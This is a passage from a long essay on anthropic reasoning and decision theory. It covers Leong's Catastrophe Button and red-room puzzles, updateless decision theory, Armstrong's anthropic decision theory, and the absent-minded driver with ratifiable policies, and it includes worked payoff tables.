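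Thomas proposes a way to choose despite cycles, based on the "beatpath" method that Schulze devised for elections. In its basic form, the method compares chains of pairwise wins, such as A beating C and C beating B. A chain's strength is the margin of its narrowest win. The method rules out an option Y if some option X has a stronger chain to Y than Y has to X. In the example with three clones, every win is by 1/2, so all the chains are equally strong and the method allows any of the options. The same is true of the Staircase, where every win is by 1/6. If B gave clone 1 three units instead of one, B would beat A by 3/2, while A's chain to B through C would still have a strength of 1/2, so the method would rule out A.

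### The Catastrophe Button

Overall averages can't produce a cycle, because they use one set for all the available options. But the set depends on which options are available. In Leong's Catastrophe Button problem, options A and B are ordinary, and option C is to press a button with consequences so terrible that nobody would choose it. Clones 1 and 2 are in the class without the button, and clone 3 would be in it only if they pressed the button. When C is unavailable, A scores 3 and B scores 4. When C is available, clone 3 counts too, and A scores 2 while B scores −333. The following payoffs are a reconstruction that fits those scores:

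| Option | Clone 1 | Clone 2 | Clone 3 | Average of clones 1 and 2 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | −1,007 | 4 | −333 |

So the button makes the clones choose A instead of B, even though they will never press it. Leong considers this absurd. There may be good reason to care about clone 3's loss of 1,007, but that loss is the same with or without the button.

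The reversal also requires that, even when nobody presses the button, clone 3 exists and fares differently under A and B. If pressing it would create clone 3, he would count as 0 under both A and B, and B would still win.

Leong had earlier given a version with the red rooms, in which the person in room 1 chooses for everyone. A gives that person 100 and each of the other 99 people −10. B gives the person in room 1 50 and the others nothing. C gives everybody −1,000 and is the only option that brings the other 99 into the class. If C is unavailable, only the person in room 1 counts, and A is better, by 100 to 50. Adding C makes all 100 people count, which changes A's average to (100 − 990)/100 = −8.9 and B's to 0.5, so B is better.

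A commenter replied that someone who cares about all the clones equally should count all of them from the start. If so, A beats B by 2 to −333 in the Catastrophe Button problem whether or not the button is there, and B always wins in the red rooms. Any other fixed degree of concern for each clone would also remove the reversal, although it might favour a different option.

Leong answered by replacing the clones with semi-clones and asking why a selfish agent should care about clone 3's payoff if she knows that she is in town and that clone 3 is on the plain under both A and B. The commenter conceded that the case for counting everyone is weaker when they are only semi-clones.

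One could try to repair overall averages by removing the worst option before deciding whom to count. This works for the Catastrophe Button, but when the options are closer together, it can remove an option that beats the eventual winner. In the example with three clones, suppose A still pays one unit to clone 3, but B pays only 0.9 to clone 1 and C pays 1.1 to clone 2. B has the lowest overall average, so we remove it. Only clones 1 and 3 then count, and A beats C by 0.5 to 0. But B would have beaten A in a direct comparison, by 0.45 to 0.

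The Harm Minimization View also lets an unattractive option affect the choice between two others, as Thomas shows with an example from Ross:

| Option | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | Does not exist |
| Act 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Act 3 | −200 | 100 |

When only acts 1 and 2 are available, act 1 harms Adam by 10 and act 2 harms nobody, so the view recommends act 2. Adding act 3 means that Eve could have had 100, so act 2 now harms her by 80. Act 3 harms Adam by 220, and act 1 still does only 10 units of harm, so the view now recommends act 1. As with the Catastrophe Button, adding an option that nobody should take reverses the choice between the other two. The button does this by changing who counts, and act 3 does it by changing how much act 2 harms Eve.

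Thomas thinks act 2 is plainly the right choice, and he proposes a condition that would require it. The condition is that if one option would beat each of the others in a direct comparison, we ought to choose it. Voting theorists call such an option the Condorcet winner. Applied to pairwise averages, the condition solves the Catastrophe Button problem. B beats A by 4 to 3 over clones 1 and 2, and also beats the catastrophe, so the clones choose B with or without the button. A is likewise the Condorcet winner in the red rooms.

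We could therefore use pairwise averages to choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and apply Schulze's method when there is a cycle. But this changes nothing when there are only two options, so it still recommends taking $1 instead of $10 from the genie who makes a million people out of one.

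## Choosing a policy before knowing who you are

Individual, pairwise and overall averages all depend on who an agent might be, given the input it has already received. Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory while trying to make sense of self-locating belief. In this theory, the agent instead chooses a response to every input it could receive before taking any of them into account, and then keeps to those responses.

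The commenter who debated the Evil Genie puzzle with Leong described the procedure step by step. List every map from inputs to actions. For each map, suppose that all your instances adopt it, and work out the whole history that follows, or the probability of each history if chance plays a part. In each history, find everyone whose welfare you care about and combine their payoffs. Then choose the map with the highest expected result. In symbols, the value of a map m is

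V(m) = Σ P(h given m) × U(h),

where the sum runs over the possible histories h, and U(h) is the combined payoff in h.

Suppose the single hitchhiker's driver has a 1% chance of not checking. The hitchhiker faces a choice on only one input, being in town with the payment due, so there are two maps, pay and refuse. Their ex ante values are 950 and 10, so he pays. This method also works when the driver is perfect. R(refuse) is then empty, but the history in which he refuses still includes his death in the desert, and that payoff still counts.

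A changing reference class causes no problem here because the agent uses the input only to look up its action. What an agent sees doesn't affect whose payoffs count.

An agent that chooses its map in advance still uses the information in the input. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an early statement of the updateless approach, gives the example of an AI that predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with 5 red and 5 white ones. The AI earns a logarithmic score, which is highest on average for a forecaster who reports accurate probabilities. The best map assigns red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, and 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red and isn't put back. An agent who updated normally would give the same forecasts. The two approaches can differ when your response to one input affects histories in which you never receive it, as the hitchhiker's response does.

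### The red rooms, map by map

In the red-room problem, action A gives 100 to the person in room 1 and −10 to each of the other 99 people. B gives 50 to the person in room 1 and nothing to the others, and C gives everybody −1,000. Only C makes every room red. A policy assigns an action to each of two inputs, a red room and a room of another colour, so there are nine policies with C available and four without it.

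Leong meant the person in room 1 to choose for everyone, but the commenter first considered a version in which each choice affects only the person who makes it. In that version, choosing A gives 100 to the person in room 1 and −10 to anyone else, and B and C work similarly. The table gives the total payoff for all 100 people under both readings.

| Choice in a red room | Choice in another room | Total if room 1 chooses for all | Total if each chooses for themselves |
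|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −890 | −890 |
| A | B | −890 | 100 |
| A | C | −890 | −98,900 |
| B | A | 50 | −940 |
| B | B | 50 | 50 |
| B | C | 50 | −98,950 |
| C | Anything | −100,000 | −100,000 |

If room 1 chooses for everyone, the best maps are those with B in a red room. If people choose for themselves, the best map has A in a red room and B elsewhere. Removing C deletes every row that contains it and leaves the other totals unchanged, so in both cases the same choice is best with or without C. Overall averages had switched from favoring A to favoring B when C was added, because they included the other 99 people only if some option could bring them into the class. The updateless calculation always includes them, which is also why the Catastrophe Button doesn't affect it.

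Leong objected that if C is unavailable, the person in the red room knows that she is in room 1, so she loses 50 by choosing B. The commenter agreed that B is a sacrifice and defended it with a simpler case. Someone makes two copies of you and asks one of them to pay $10 so that the other can have a million. Before the copying, you would want the copy who is asked to pay to do so.

### Adding up or averaging

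The procedure leaves open how to combine the payoffs of several people. This doesn't matter in the hitchhiker problem, since every history contains exactly one hitchhiker. The commenter gave an example where it matters. An event E has a probability of 1/4, and if it happens, eight clones of you appear. You and any clones wake in identical rooms without knowing whether E happened. Each of you can ask for a dollar to be paid either if E happened or if it didn't.

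| | Dollar if E happened | Dollar if E did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 1/4 × 9 = 2.25 | 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Averaging | 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 | 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 |

Someone who adds up the payoffs will bet on E, as a thirder would, and someone who averages them will bet against it, as a halfer would. The reference class is the same whichever bet you choose, so you can't work out which bet is right from the class alone. The commenter concluded that adding and averaging are "measures of caring", which the agent has to supply separately.

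Leong replied that thirders and halfers should make the same bets, because thirders account for the number of winners when they assign probabilities, while halfers account for it when they make the decision. But this assumes that the halfer has already decided to add up the winnings of all nine people.

Repeating the experiment would not settle the matter either. In 400 runs, E would happen about 100 times and produce 900 participants, while the other 300 runs would produce 300 participants. Three quarters of the participants would find that E had happened, even though it happened in only a quarter of the runs. Armstrong makes the same point about Sleeping Beauty: how often she guesses correctly depends on whether one counts guesses or experiments.

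When the agent's policy determines how many people exist, the choice between adding and averaging matters even without uncertainty. In the Dilution Genie problem, an agent who adds compares $2,000,000 with $10 and chooses the first option, while an agent who averages compares $2 with $10 and chooses the second. Choosing a policy in advance prevents the input from changing who counts, but the policy can still affect who exists.

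Wei Dai accepted this, and remarked that updateless decision theory generally turns anthropic problems, those about reasoning from one's own existence, into ethical ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* complained that the theory corrects mistaken assumptions but "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". The complaint is fair for the genies but weaker for the hitchhiker, where any agent who cares about the same person in every history reaches the same answer.

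### Who counts

The formal theory requires a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history, but it doesn't restrict what the numbers depend on. Leong asked why everyone in a problem should count. If one of the agents were an ape, for example, the function could count only the humans.

For the red rooms, the commenter granted that the answer depends on how much you care about the people in the other rooms. Suppose you give each of them a weight of w, where w = 1 means you care about them as much as you do about the person in room 1. Then A is worth 100 − 990w and B is worth 50, so A is better if w is below 5/99, or about 5%. Someone who cares equally about every clone, however altered, picks B, while someone who cares nothing for altered clones picks A. Option C doesn't win at any weight from 0 to 1, so including it still makes no difference.

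But the weight could depend on the option. Suppose you care only about exact clones. Under C, the other 99 people have your memories and count fully, while under A and B they are only semi-clones and don't count. The scores are then 100 for A, 50 for B and −100,000 for C. People count under one option but not another, even though they exist under both. Leong found this feature of individual averages counterintuitive.

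We can do the same with 100 hitchhikers. A utility function that averages only over those who reach town assigns 950 to paying and 1,000 to refusing, so an updateless agent with that function refuses to pay. Leong considered this an abuse of the theory, because a single function has to evaluate the whole map, including what people do in the desert. Suppose those left behind could either crawl to a well and survive or stay where they are and die. A function that counts only people in town assigns both choices the same value.

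Leong preferred to start from selfish agents, arguing that we can translate concern for others into selfish payoffs. If Alice has a welfare of 1 and Bob has 2, and both care about Alice ten times as much as about Bob, we can treat them as two selfish people with payoffs of 10 × 1 + 2 = 12 each. This is harmless for a fixed group but needs care when the group can grow. If we add Carol, who has a welfare of 0 and cares about Alice and Bob as they do, she also gets 12. The total payoff then rises from 24 to 36 although nobody's welfare has improved, while the average stays at 12.

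### How early is "beforehand"?

Ex ante value also depends on the moment from which one measures it. Leong asked whether to include only agents who were once in an identical situation, or also those whose situations were equivalent (one wakes in a red room and another in a green one), or even those who never had a remotely similar experience. The commenter suggested using the beliefs one had at some fixed moment in the past. They compared this to choosing a Bayesian prior, where one can ask whether even the belief that one is human counts as prior or as evidence. They regarded these questions as separate from the theory.

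The reference class can still change which policy this approach recommends. In the imperfect blackmail problem, a victim who would pay loses 100 and one who would refuse loses 10 on average, so refusing is better from any point at which you know you might be a victim. But suppose you choose at an earlier point, when you are equally likely to become the victim or the blackmailer. Suppose also that the blackmailer keeps the 100 and can carry out his threat at no cost, and hold his behaviour fixed. The average result is (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 if victims pay and (−10 + 0)/2 = −5 if they refuse, so paying is better from this earlier point.

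Mathematical knowledge raises a similar difficulty. The commenter imagined an agent that builds a more powerful successor, which will face a bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. The builder can't compute the digit and treats both answers as equally likely. The successor can compute it easily, but the builder may want it to act as if both answers were still equally likely, even after it has proved which is correct. The commenter called this logical updatelessness and said that several attempts to construct a prior that treats mathematical facts as uncertain in this way had mostly failed.

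### Reasons for keeping to the policy

LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's desires at different times conflict, as when someone sets an alarm in the evening and keeps snoozing it in the morning. The commenter's main defence was similar, that an agent that expects to meet Parfit's driver and can rewrite itself will rewrite itself to pay. The commenter said that this line of research began as part of an effort to give AI human values and keep them stable, and thought it made little sense to study a theory that an AI would discard as soon as it foresaw such problems.

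Leong asked why an agent should feel bound by its earlier view once it has more information. Schwarz accepts that someone who can commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem before the prediction should do so. But on his account, the commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan rather than making a decision. Someone who can't bind themselves, or never thought to, still has a decision to make when they face the boxes.

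The LessWrong post *You're Not One "You"* develops this objection with a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 on heads if and only if a nearly infallible predictor forecasts that you would pay $1 on tails. Before the toss, someone who would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and someone who would refuse expects $0. But if the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $1.

The post then divides the bet among three people. Alice accepts it, Bob collects the winnings on heads, and Clare has to pay on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves, so Alice wants Clare to pay but Clare has no reason to. Likewise, you before the toss and you after tails may care about different future people, and may disagree without either being irrational. Defenders of updateless or functional decision theory point out that people who follow these theories do better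 on average. According to the post, this argument is circular, because "on average" means from the standpoint before the toss, and the dispute is over whether that standpoint should decide. The post applies the same criticism to evidential decision theorists who cite their better results after tails.

One commenter replied with the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents who consider what they would have done on the other result do better whether the coin lands heads or tails. With the same stakes, suppose the predictor asks for $1 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $2 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. Those who pay end up with $1 either way, and those who refuse end up with nothing. Comparing people who saw the same result is enough to show this, without taking the standpoint of anyone before the toss. By contrast, people who refuse after tails in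 the original bet, or in town in the imperfect hitchhiker problem, end up better off than those who pay in the same situation.

Another commenter thought the updateless view might undermine its own use of expected utility. A standard reason for maximising expected utility is that an agent's decisions should be consistent with each other, but an agent who only ever chooses one policy makes only one decision.

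*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but gives up the claim that they follow from decision theory alone, treating them instead as "cooperating with your past self". This suits the hitchhiker, whose past self has an interest in the outcome. It is less helpful for semi-clones who grew up in different countries, because they share no past self to cooperate with.

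### Agents who share an ancestor

Leong took the commenter's concession about semi-clones as a sign that updateless decision theory was underdefined. The commenter then proposed that two agents belong together if their goals are fully cooperative, or if they have a common ancestor, meaning an earlier agent from whom both developed. If one agent belongs with a second and the second with a third, the first and third also belong together. The commenter called the resulting groups reference classes, but they differ from R(X), so they are called teams here. The rule identifies agents whose decisions should be linked, but it doesn't specify how to weigh their payoffs. The hitchhiker in town is on the same team as his earlier self in the desert, and the exact clones in the Catastrophe Button problem are all on one team.

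Leong objected that such chains could join everybody. Suppose agent A passes through state A1 and then A2, and agent B passes through B1 and then B2. Each state includes everything the agent remembers. An infinite universe almost certainly contains an agent C who passes through A1, forgets, and then passes through B1. C shares an earlier state with A and another with B, so all three are on the same team, although A and B have nothing to do with each other.

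The commenter answered that an infinite universe doesn't give two people a common ancestor if they weren't copied from the same person, and that the rule was only for limited problems in which one can tell who descended from whom. Leong replied that C need not exist to connect A and B. Updateless decision theory considers even very improbable possibilities, so any real chance of C would be enough. The commenter then required the common ancestor to be certain. They admitted that this made the rule discontinuous, since a 99% chance of a common ancestor would be treated the same as no chance, but thought it worked for many problems because we simplify them until facts like this are certain.

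The ancestor rule's requirement of certainty is hard to meet outside such problems. Leong raised the possibility of a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance with false memories. If you might be one that falsely remembers the coin landing tails, you have no certain ancestor in common with anyone who took the bet, and the rule no longer gives you a reason to pay. A more gradual rule would give a small doubt a small effect. In the $2 bet, suppose you have probability e of being such a brain, and paying would cost the brain $1. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − e) × 0.50 − e × 1 = 0.50 − 1.5e, which stays positive until e reaches 1/3. But this calculation already assumes that you care equally about the brain and the real bettor, which the ancestor rule was supposed to establish.

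In another discussion, a commenter suggested that the ancestor need not be real. You can ask what you would have believed without a piece of evidence, whether or not you ever lacked it, and cooperate with others who would have started from the same beliefs. You then don't have to trace anybody's history, but the ancestor depends on which evidence you choose to set aside.

The commenter who proposed the rule eventually conceded that updateless decision theory applies only to a limited range of problems. It can handle an agent who may forget and return to an earlier state of mind, which ordinary expected utility theory can't. But the commenter said that if there is even a small chance of more than one team, the problem belongs to game theory. Leong observed that the limits of expected utility theory are stated openly, while those of updateless decision theory had apparently never been described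 outside their conversation.

The Alignment Forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if all players have the same preferences, everyone following UDT is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. By all following it, they reach the highest expected utility available. The argument doesn't extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma or to ten selfish sleepers. Even shared preferences may not be enough if several policies are equally good. If two players each win only by naming the same colour, they can both say red or both say blue, and the theory gives them no way to choose between the two. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists as an open problem how separate agents who follow the theory can predict and trust each other.

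### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong describes his anthropic decision theory as the version of updateless and functional decision theory for problems of self-location. It uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, such as 1/2 for each side of a coin, and does not use Beauty's credence on waking. Given those probabilities, what she should do depends on her preferences.

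Armstrong works out how much different Beauties would pay for the coupon that pays £1 after tails. His definitions of selfishness are clearest in the incubator version. After heads, either Beauty or an identical agent called Snow White exists, with probability 1/4 each, and after tails both exist. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the agent who is physically her, so a world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White after tails, but after heads she values whichever of them exists.

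| Beauty's preferences | Expected gain at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of all copies | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2 | £0.67 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x | £0.50 |
| Physically selfish | 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4 | £0.67 |
| Psychologically selfish | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x | £0.50 |

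An average also depends on who else it includes. If Beauty includes k other people whom the bet doesn't affect in the average, her highest price is (2 + 2k)/(4 + 3k). That is £0.50 when k is 0, about £0.65 when k is 10, and close to £0.67 when k is large. Armstrong compares this to the way a halfer's probabilities change with the choice of reference class.

For Beauties who care about each other, Armstrong derives these prices from the principle that an agent can commit herself in advance. That principle doesn't cover selfish copies, because their goals differ. For them he adds a second principle, that agents should decide alike in two situations with the same possible combinations of decisions and the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist may object that this second principle tacitly relies on evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that selfish agents could regard it as a deal that each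 of them would like all the others to keep.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical by introducing linkings. A linking restricts which combinations of decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who believe that they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both to defect. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking. Linked agents who differ, such as semi-clones with conflicting tastes, may still need to agree on how to divide the gains, a problem Armstrong leaves aside.

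In every problem Armstrong solves, chance determines the population, and the agent only bets on it. Even these bets can give strange results for an agent who maximizes average welfare. Suppose you are such an agent, and humanity will number 100 if it survives and 10 if it doesn't, with equal odds. You can have a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The first adds 0.5 × 1/100 = £0.005 to expected average welfare, and the second adds 0.5 × (0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1/10) = £0.0275. You would choose the second, although both are equally likely to pay. Armstrong says this choice looks like a fear of doom but is only a quirk of caring about averages.

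Armstrong leaves Adam and Eve and the UN++ government, whose choices do affect how many people exist, to a later paper. But nothing in his definition excludes such cases, so we can apply it to a Dilution Genie that waits for the original's answer before making any clones. Agents who care about the total take the larger sum, and those who care about the average take the smaller. Physically selfish agents take the larger sum, because the original gets $1,000,001 instead of $10 and each clone gets $1 instead of never existing and getting nothing. Psychologically selfish agents take the smaller sum, because each expects $2 if there are a million of them, but if there is only the original, they all value his $10 as their own. The two kinds of selfishness thus lead to the same choices as overall and individual averages. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since agents able to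 change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

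## Beliefs about who you are that fit the policy you follow

An agent who follows updateless decision theory never has to work out which instance it is. Game theorists who study forgetful players still ask that question, but they start with the policy the agent expects to follow. That policy determines how often each instance occurs, and so how likely the agent is to be each of them. They then ask whether any one instance, given those probabilities, would gain by departing from the policy while all the others keep to it. If none would, the policy is ratifiable. Different policies may still have different reference classes, but they test each policy using only its own class.

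### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

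Suppose that he cannot randomise. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that someone with this plan is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to exit. Yet he has learned nothing, because he knew he would reach a junction, and his preferences have not changed. If he also realises that he would have reasoned this way at the first junction and exited there, he can infer that he is at the first junction now and should continue after all. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between the principle that we should keep to a plan unless our information or preferences change and the principle that we should maximise expected payoff at every moment, given what we believe.

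The conflict remains if he can randomise. Let p be the probability that he continues at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the ex ante value is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin at each junction. If he made many trips with this policy, he would reach the second junction about twice for every three times he reached the first. So when he finds himself at a junction, his credence that it is the first is 3/5.

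His best choice depends on how much he thinks he is deciding. If he thinks he can choose a new probability p of continuing at this junction and any later one, his expected payoff is 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3. He expects 9/5 from changing to 1/3 and only 8/5 from keeping to 2/3, so he abandons his plan. The only policy he would have no reason to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an ex ante value of about 1.19.

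Now suppose he thinks he is deciding only what to do at this junction, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 if he meets another. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first junction, his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 as well, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein called this the modified multiself approach, because it treats the driver at each junction as a separate self who takes the other's behaviour as given.

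### Is there a paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but denied that this is a paradox. They held that a driver at one junction can choose his action only at that junction. He knows that he will reason the same way at the other junction, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. On this view, the multiself approach is the only correct one, and a driver who thinks he can reset both probabilities is mistaken.

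Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that these assumptions are plausible but not compulsory. Their critics had described the driver's control over a junction where he isn't as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process leads him to treat his present choice as a single event, with no bearing on what he does when the same circumstances recur. This is the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, but it involves one person rather than a person and a predictor.

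They also offered a new version of the puzzle, in which a computer program chooses the driver's policy at each junction. He can accept its answer, or replace the program with one that continues with some other probability from then on. Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes that he would have accepted this at any earlier junction. By the calculation above, replacing it with a program that continues with probability 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5.

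However, a driver who would always take such an offer can't consistently believe this. He would have replaced the program at the first junction, and the new one would have run automatically at the second, so he can only see the offer at the first. There, continuing with probability 1/3 is worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, less than the 4/3 he would get by following the original program. The driver's mistake is to estimate his position from one policy while adopting another.

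Other replies changed the problem in different ways. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern had the driver assume that any reconsideration takes place at the first junction. They objected that if wanting to change the plan is evidence that he is at the first junction, being content with it should be informative too. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom may reach a junction first. In the only equilibrium where both agents follow the same policy, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't achieve this because he can't give different instructions to two selves with the same input.

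Piccione and Rubinstein mentioned a more radical response, which is to refuse to apply expected utility to positions like the driver's. In Savage's classic theory of expected utility, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. But whether the driver is ever at the second junction depends on his own choice, since he gets there only by continuing at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein did not settle on any resolution, although they thought it obvious that a driver who can commit himself should commit to 2/3.

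### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

The driver's credence of 3/5 comes from the thirding formula used for additive games, except that the policy now affects the numbers in it. If nᵢ is the expected number of times that instance i occurs, and N is the expected number of instances with the same input, the credence in being instance i is

P(i) = nᵢ / N.

For the driver, n is 1 at the first junction and p at the second, so N = 1 + p.

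Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every policy with the highest ex ante value is ratifiable for a causal reasoner with these credences. Suppose a policy isn't ratifiable, because an instance would expect to gain by choosing some action a. Let gᵢ be the gain if instance i alone switches to a. Someone who doesn't know which instance she is then expects to gain Σ nᵢgᵢ / N by switching. If the policy is changed so that every instance switches to a with a tiny probability ε, the chance that two of them switch in the same run is of the order of ε² and can be ignored. The ex ante value therefore rises by about ε × Σ nᵢgᵢ. This is εN times the expected gain of a single instance, so it is also positive, and the original policy didn't have the highest ex ante value.

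In the driver's case, the slope of V(p) is 4 − 6p. At a junction, the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope divided by N, so both are zero at p = 2/3. Cooper and colleagues report that Oesterheld and Conitzer turned this proof into an exact test in 2022. A policy is ratifiable if and only if no slight shift towards any action would, to a first approximation, raise the ex ante value.

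Dividing by N caused trouble when we compared options with classes of different sizes, but it is harmless here. The policy the agent expects to follow determines N, so N stays the same while one instance considers a departure. In the game we are considering, Beauty can press Left to get 3 and end the experiment on Monday, or press Right to get 2 and go on to a second waking with the same choice. If she expects always to press Left, she is certain that it is Monday. Pressing Right would bring 2 now and 3 at the second waking, so always pressing Left is not ratifiable. If she expects always to press Right, the two wakings are equally likely. Pressing Left would make her total 3 if it is Monday and 5 if it is the second waking. The average is 4, the same as for keeping to the policy, so always pressing Right is ratifiable, and it is also the best policy ex ante.

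The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. Grove and Halpern pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip before it starts, but would refuse that price at the first junction he meets. The two values differ because thirding weights each journey by the number of junctions it reaches, and only journeys that reach both have a nonzero payoff. This difference does not depend on making a decision. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. At the start, her credence that the car will leave at the first junction is 1/2. When she is at a junction, her credence that it is the first is 2/3, so her credence that the car leaves at the first junction falls to 1/3.

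The theorem assumes that each position belongs to exactly one group of positions that the agent can't tell apart. This assumption fails, for example, if a driver recognises the first junction when he is there but can't rule it out when he is at the second. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the assumption and gives a counterexample in which the best policy is not ratifiable. It also shows that, in such problems, an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

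### Ratifiable policies that are not the best

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the first exit is worth 1 to the driver, the second 0, and never exiting 2. If he expects to exit at every junction, he is certain that he is at the first. Continuing once would take him to the second, where he would exit and get 0 instead of 1. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable, even though always continuing would earn him 2.

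The ex ante value is now 1 − p + 2p², with a slope of 4p − 1. Always continuing is ratifiable too, and so is continuing with probability 1/4, where the slope is zero. That last policy is worth 7/8, less than any other. Passing the test shows only that no single instance can improve matters by deviating alone. Conitzer's theorem gives a stronger guarantee for additive games, where a causal thirder always does as well as possible. When the class can change, we know only that the best policy is one she could follow.

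The theorem also depends on being able to randomise. With the original payoffs, a driver who can't randomise has no ratifiable policy. If he expects to continue, exiting looks better by 2 to 1. If he expects to exit, continuing once and then exiting looks better by 4 to 0. The discussion post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a response to the paper of the same name by Aumann and colleagues, lists both failings. It also asks why Aumann and colleagues did not simply have the driver remember the best plan, or work it out again at each junction, and carry it out. An updateless agent would do this and avoid every bad equilibrium, but that doesn't settle whether the plan still makes sense from the driver's current position.

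### Evidential reasoning and double counting

An evidential reasoner evaluates each p as if he used it at both junctions, and adjusts his credences to match. With thirding, the driver's score for p is

[1 × (4p − 3p²) + p × (4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = 2V(p) / (1 + p).

The factor of 2 appears because every journey with a nonzero payoff reaches two junctions and so is counted twice. Dividing by 1 + p then favours policies that reach fewer junctions on average, so the driver exits too often. The score is highest at p ≈ 0.53, where the ex ante value is only about 1.275. The same double counting caused the evidential thirder's mistake in one of Conitzer's games.

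Halfing removes the fault for an evidential reasoner, whose score for p is simply V(p), so he chooses the best policy, p = 2/3. But a halfer who reasons causally departs from that policy. At p = 2/3, one journey in three reaches only the first junction and the others reach both, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing then seems to be worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, and exiting only 1/3 × 4 = 4/3.

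| How the driver reasons at a junction | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding, causal | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Thirding, causal for the past but resetting any later junction | 0.444 | 1.185 |
| Thirding, evidential | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Halfing, causal | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Halfing, evidential | 0.667 | 1.333 |

Tewolde and colleagues, again crediting Oesterheld and Conitzer, state that every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for evidential halfers, and that every equilibrium for evidential halfers is also one for causal thirders. Neither statement holds in reverse.

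In a simplified version of one of their games, a player earns 5 only by choosing Left and then choosing Right when the same input appears again. Choosing Centre ends the game with nothing. Always choosing Centre is ratifiable for a causal thirder, because a player who deviated to Left once would still choose Centre at the next turn and earn nothing. An evidential halfer rejects this policy, because choosing Left and Right with equal probability at every turn is worth 1/4 × 5 = 1.25. The evidential halfer has to consider randomising to find this better policy, since always choosing Left and always choosing Right both earn nothing.

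An evidential halfer can still end up with a poor policy when there are several inputs, because she changes her response to one input while holding the others fixed. Suppose you can stop and take 1, or go on to a room where you choose between 0 and 3. One policy is to stop, but choose 0 if you reach the room. Given that choice, going on would get you 0, so you stop. The definitions don't test the choice of 0, because they cover only inputs that the policy makes possible, and nobody following this policy reaches the room.

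So the best policy is still guaranteed to be an equilibrium when a policy leaves some class empty, but the test then doesn't determine what to do on the missing input. The guarantee still doesn't cover the hitchhiker problem unless the driver's forecast involves an instance of the hitchhiker.

### Sleepers, hitchhikers and blackmail victims

The calculations below are new, since none of the works cited here applies the method to the ten sleepers or to the hitchhiker, but they use only the formulas above. Suppose the ten sleepers have forgotten their names, so they share an input, and each presses button 2 with probability q, independently of the others. The researchers always wake a first sleeper, and wake the other nine with probability q. A sleeper who is awake therefore has a credence of 1/(1 + 9q) that she is the first.

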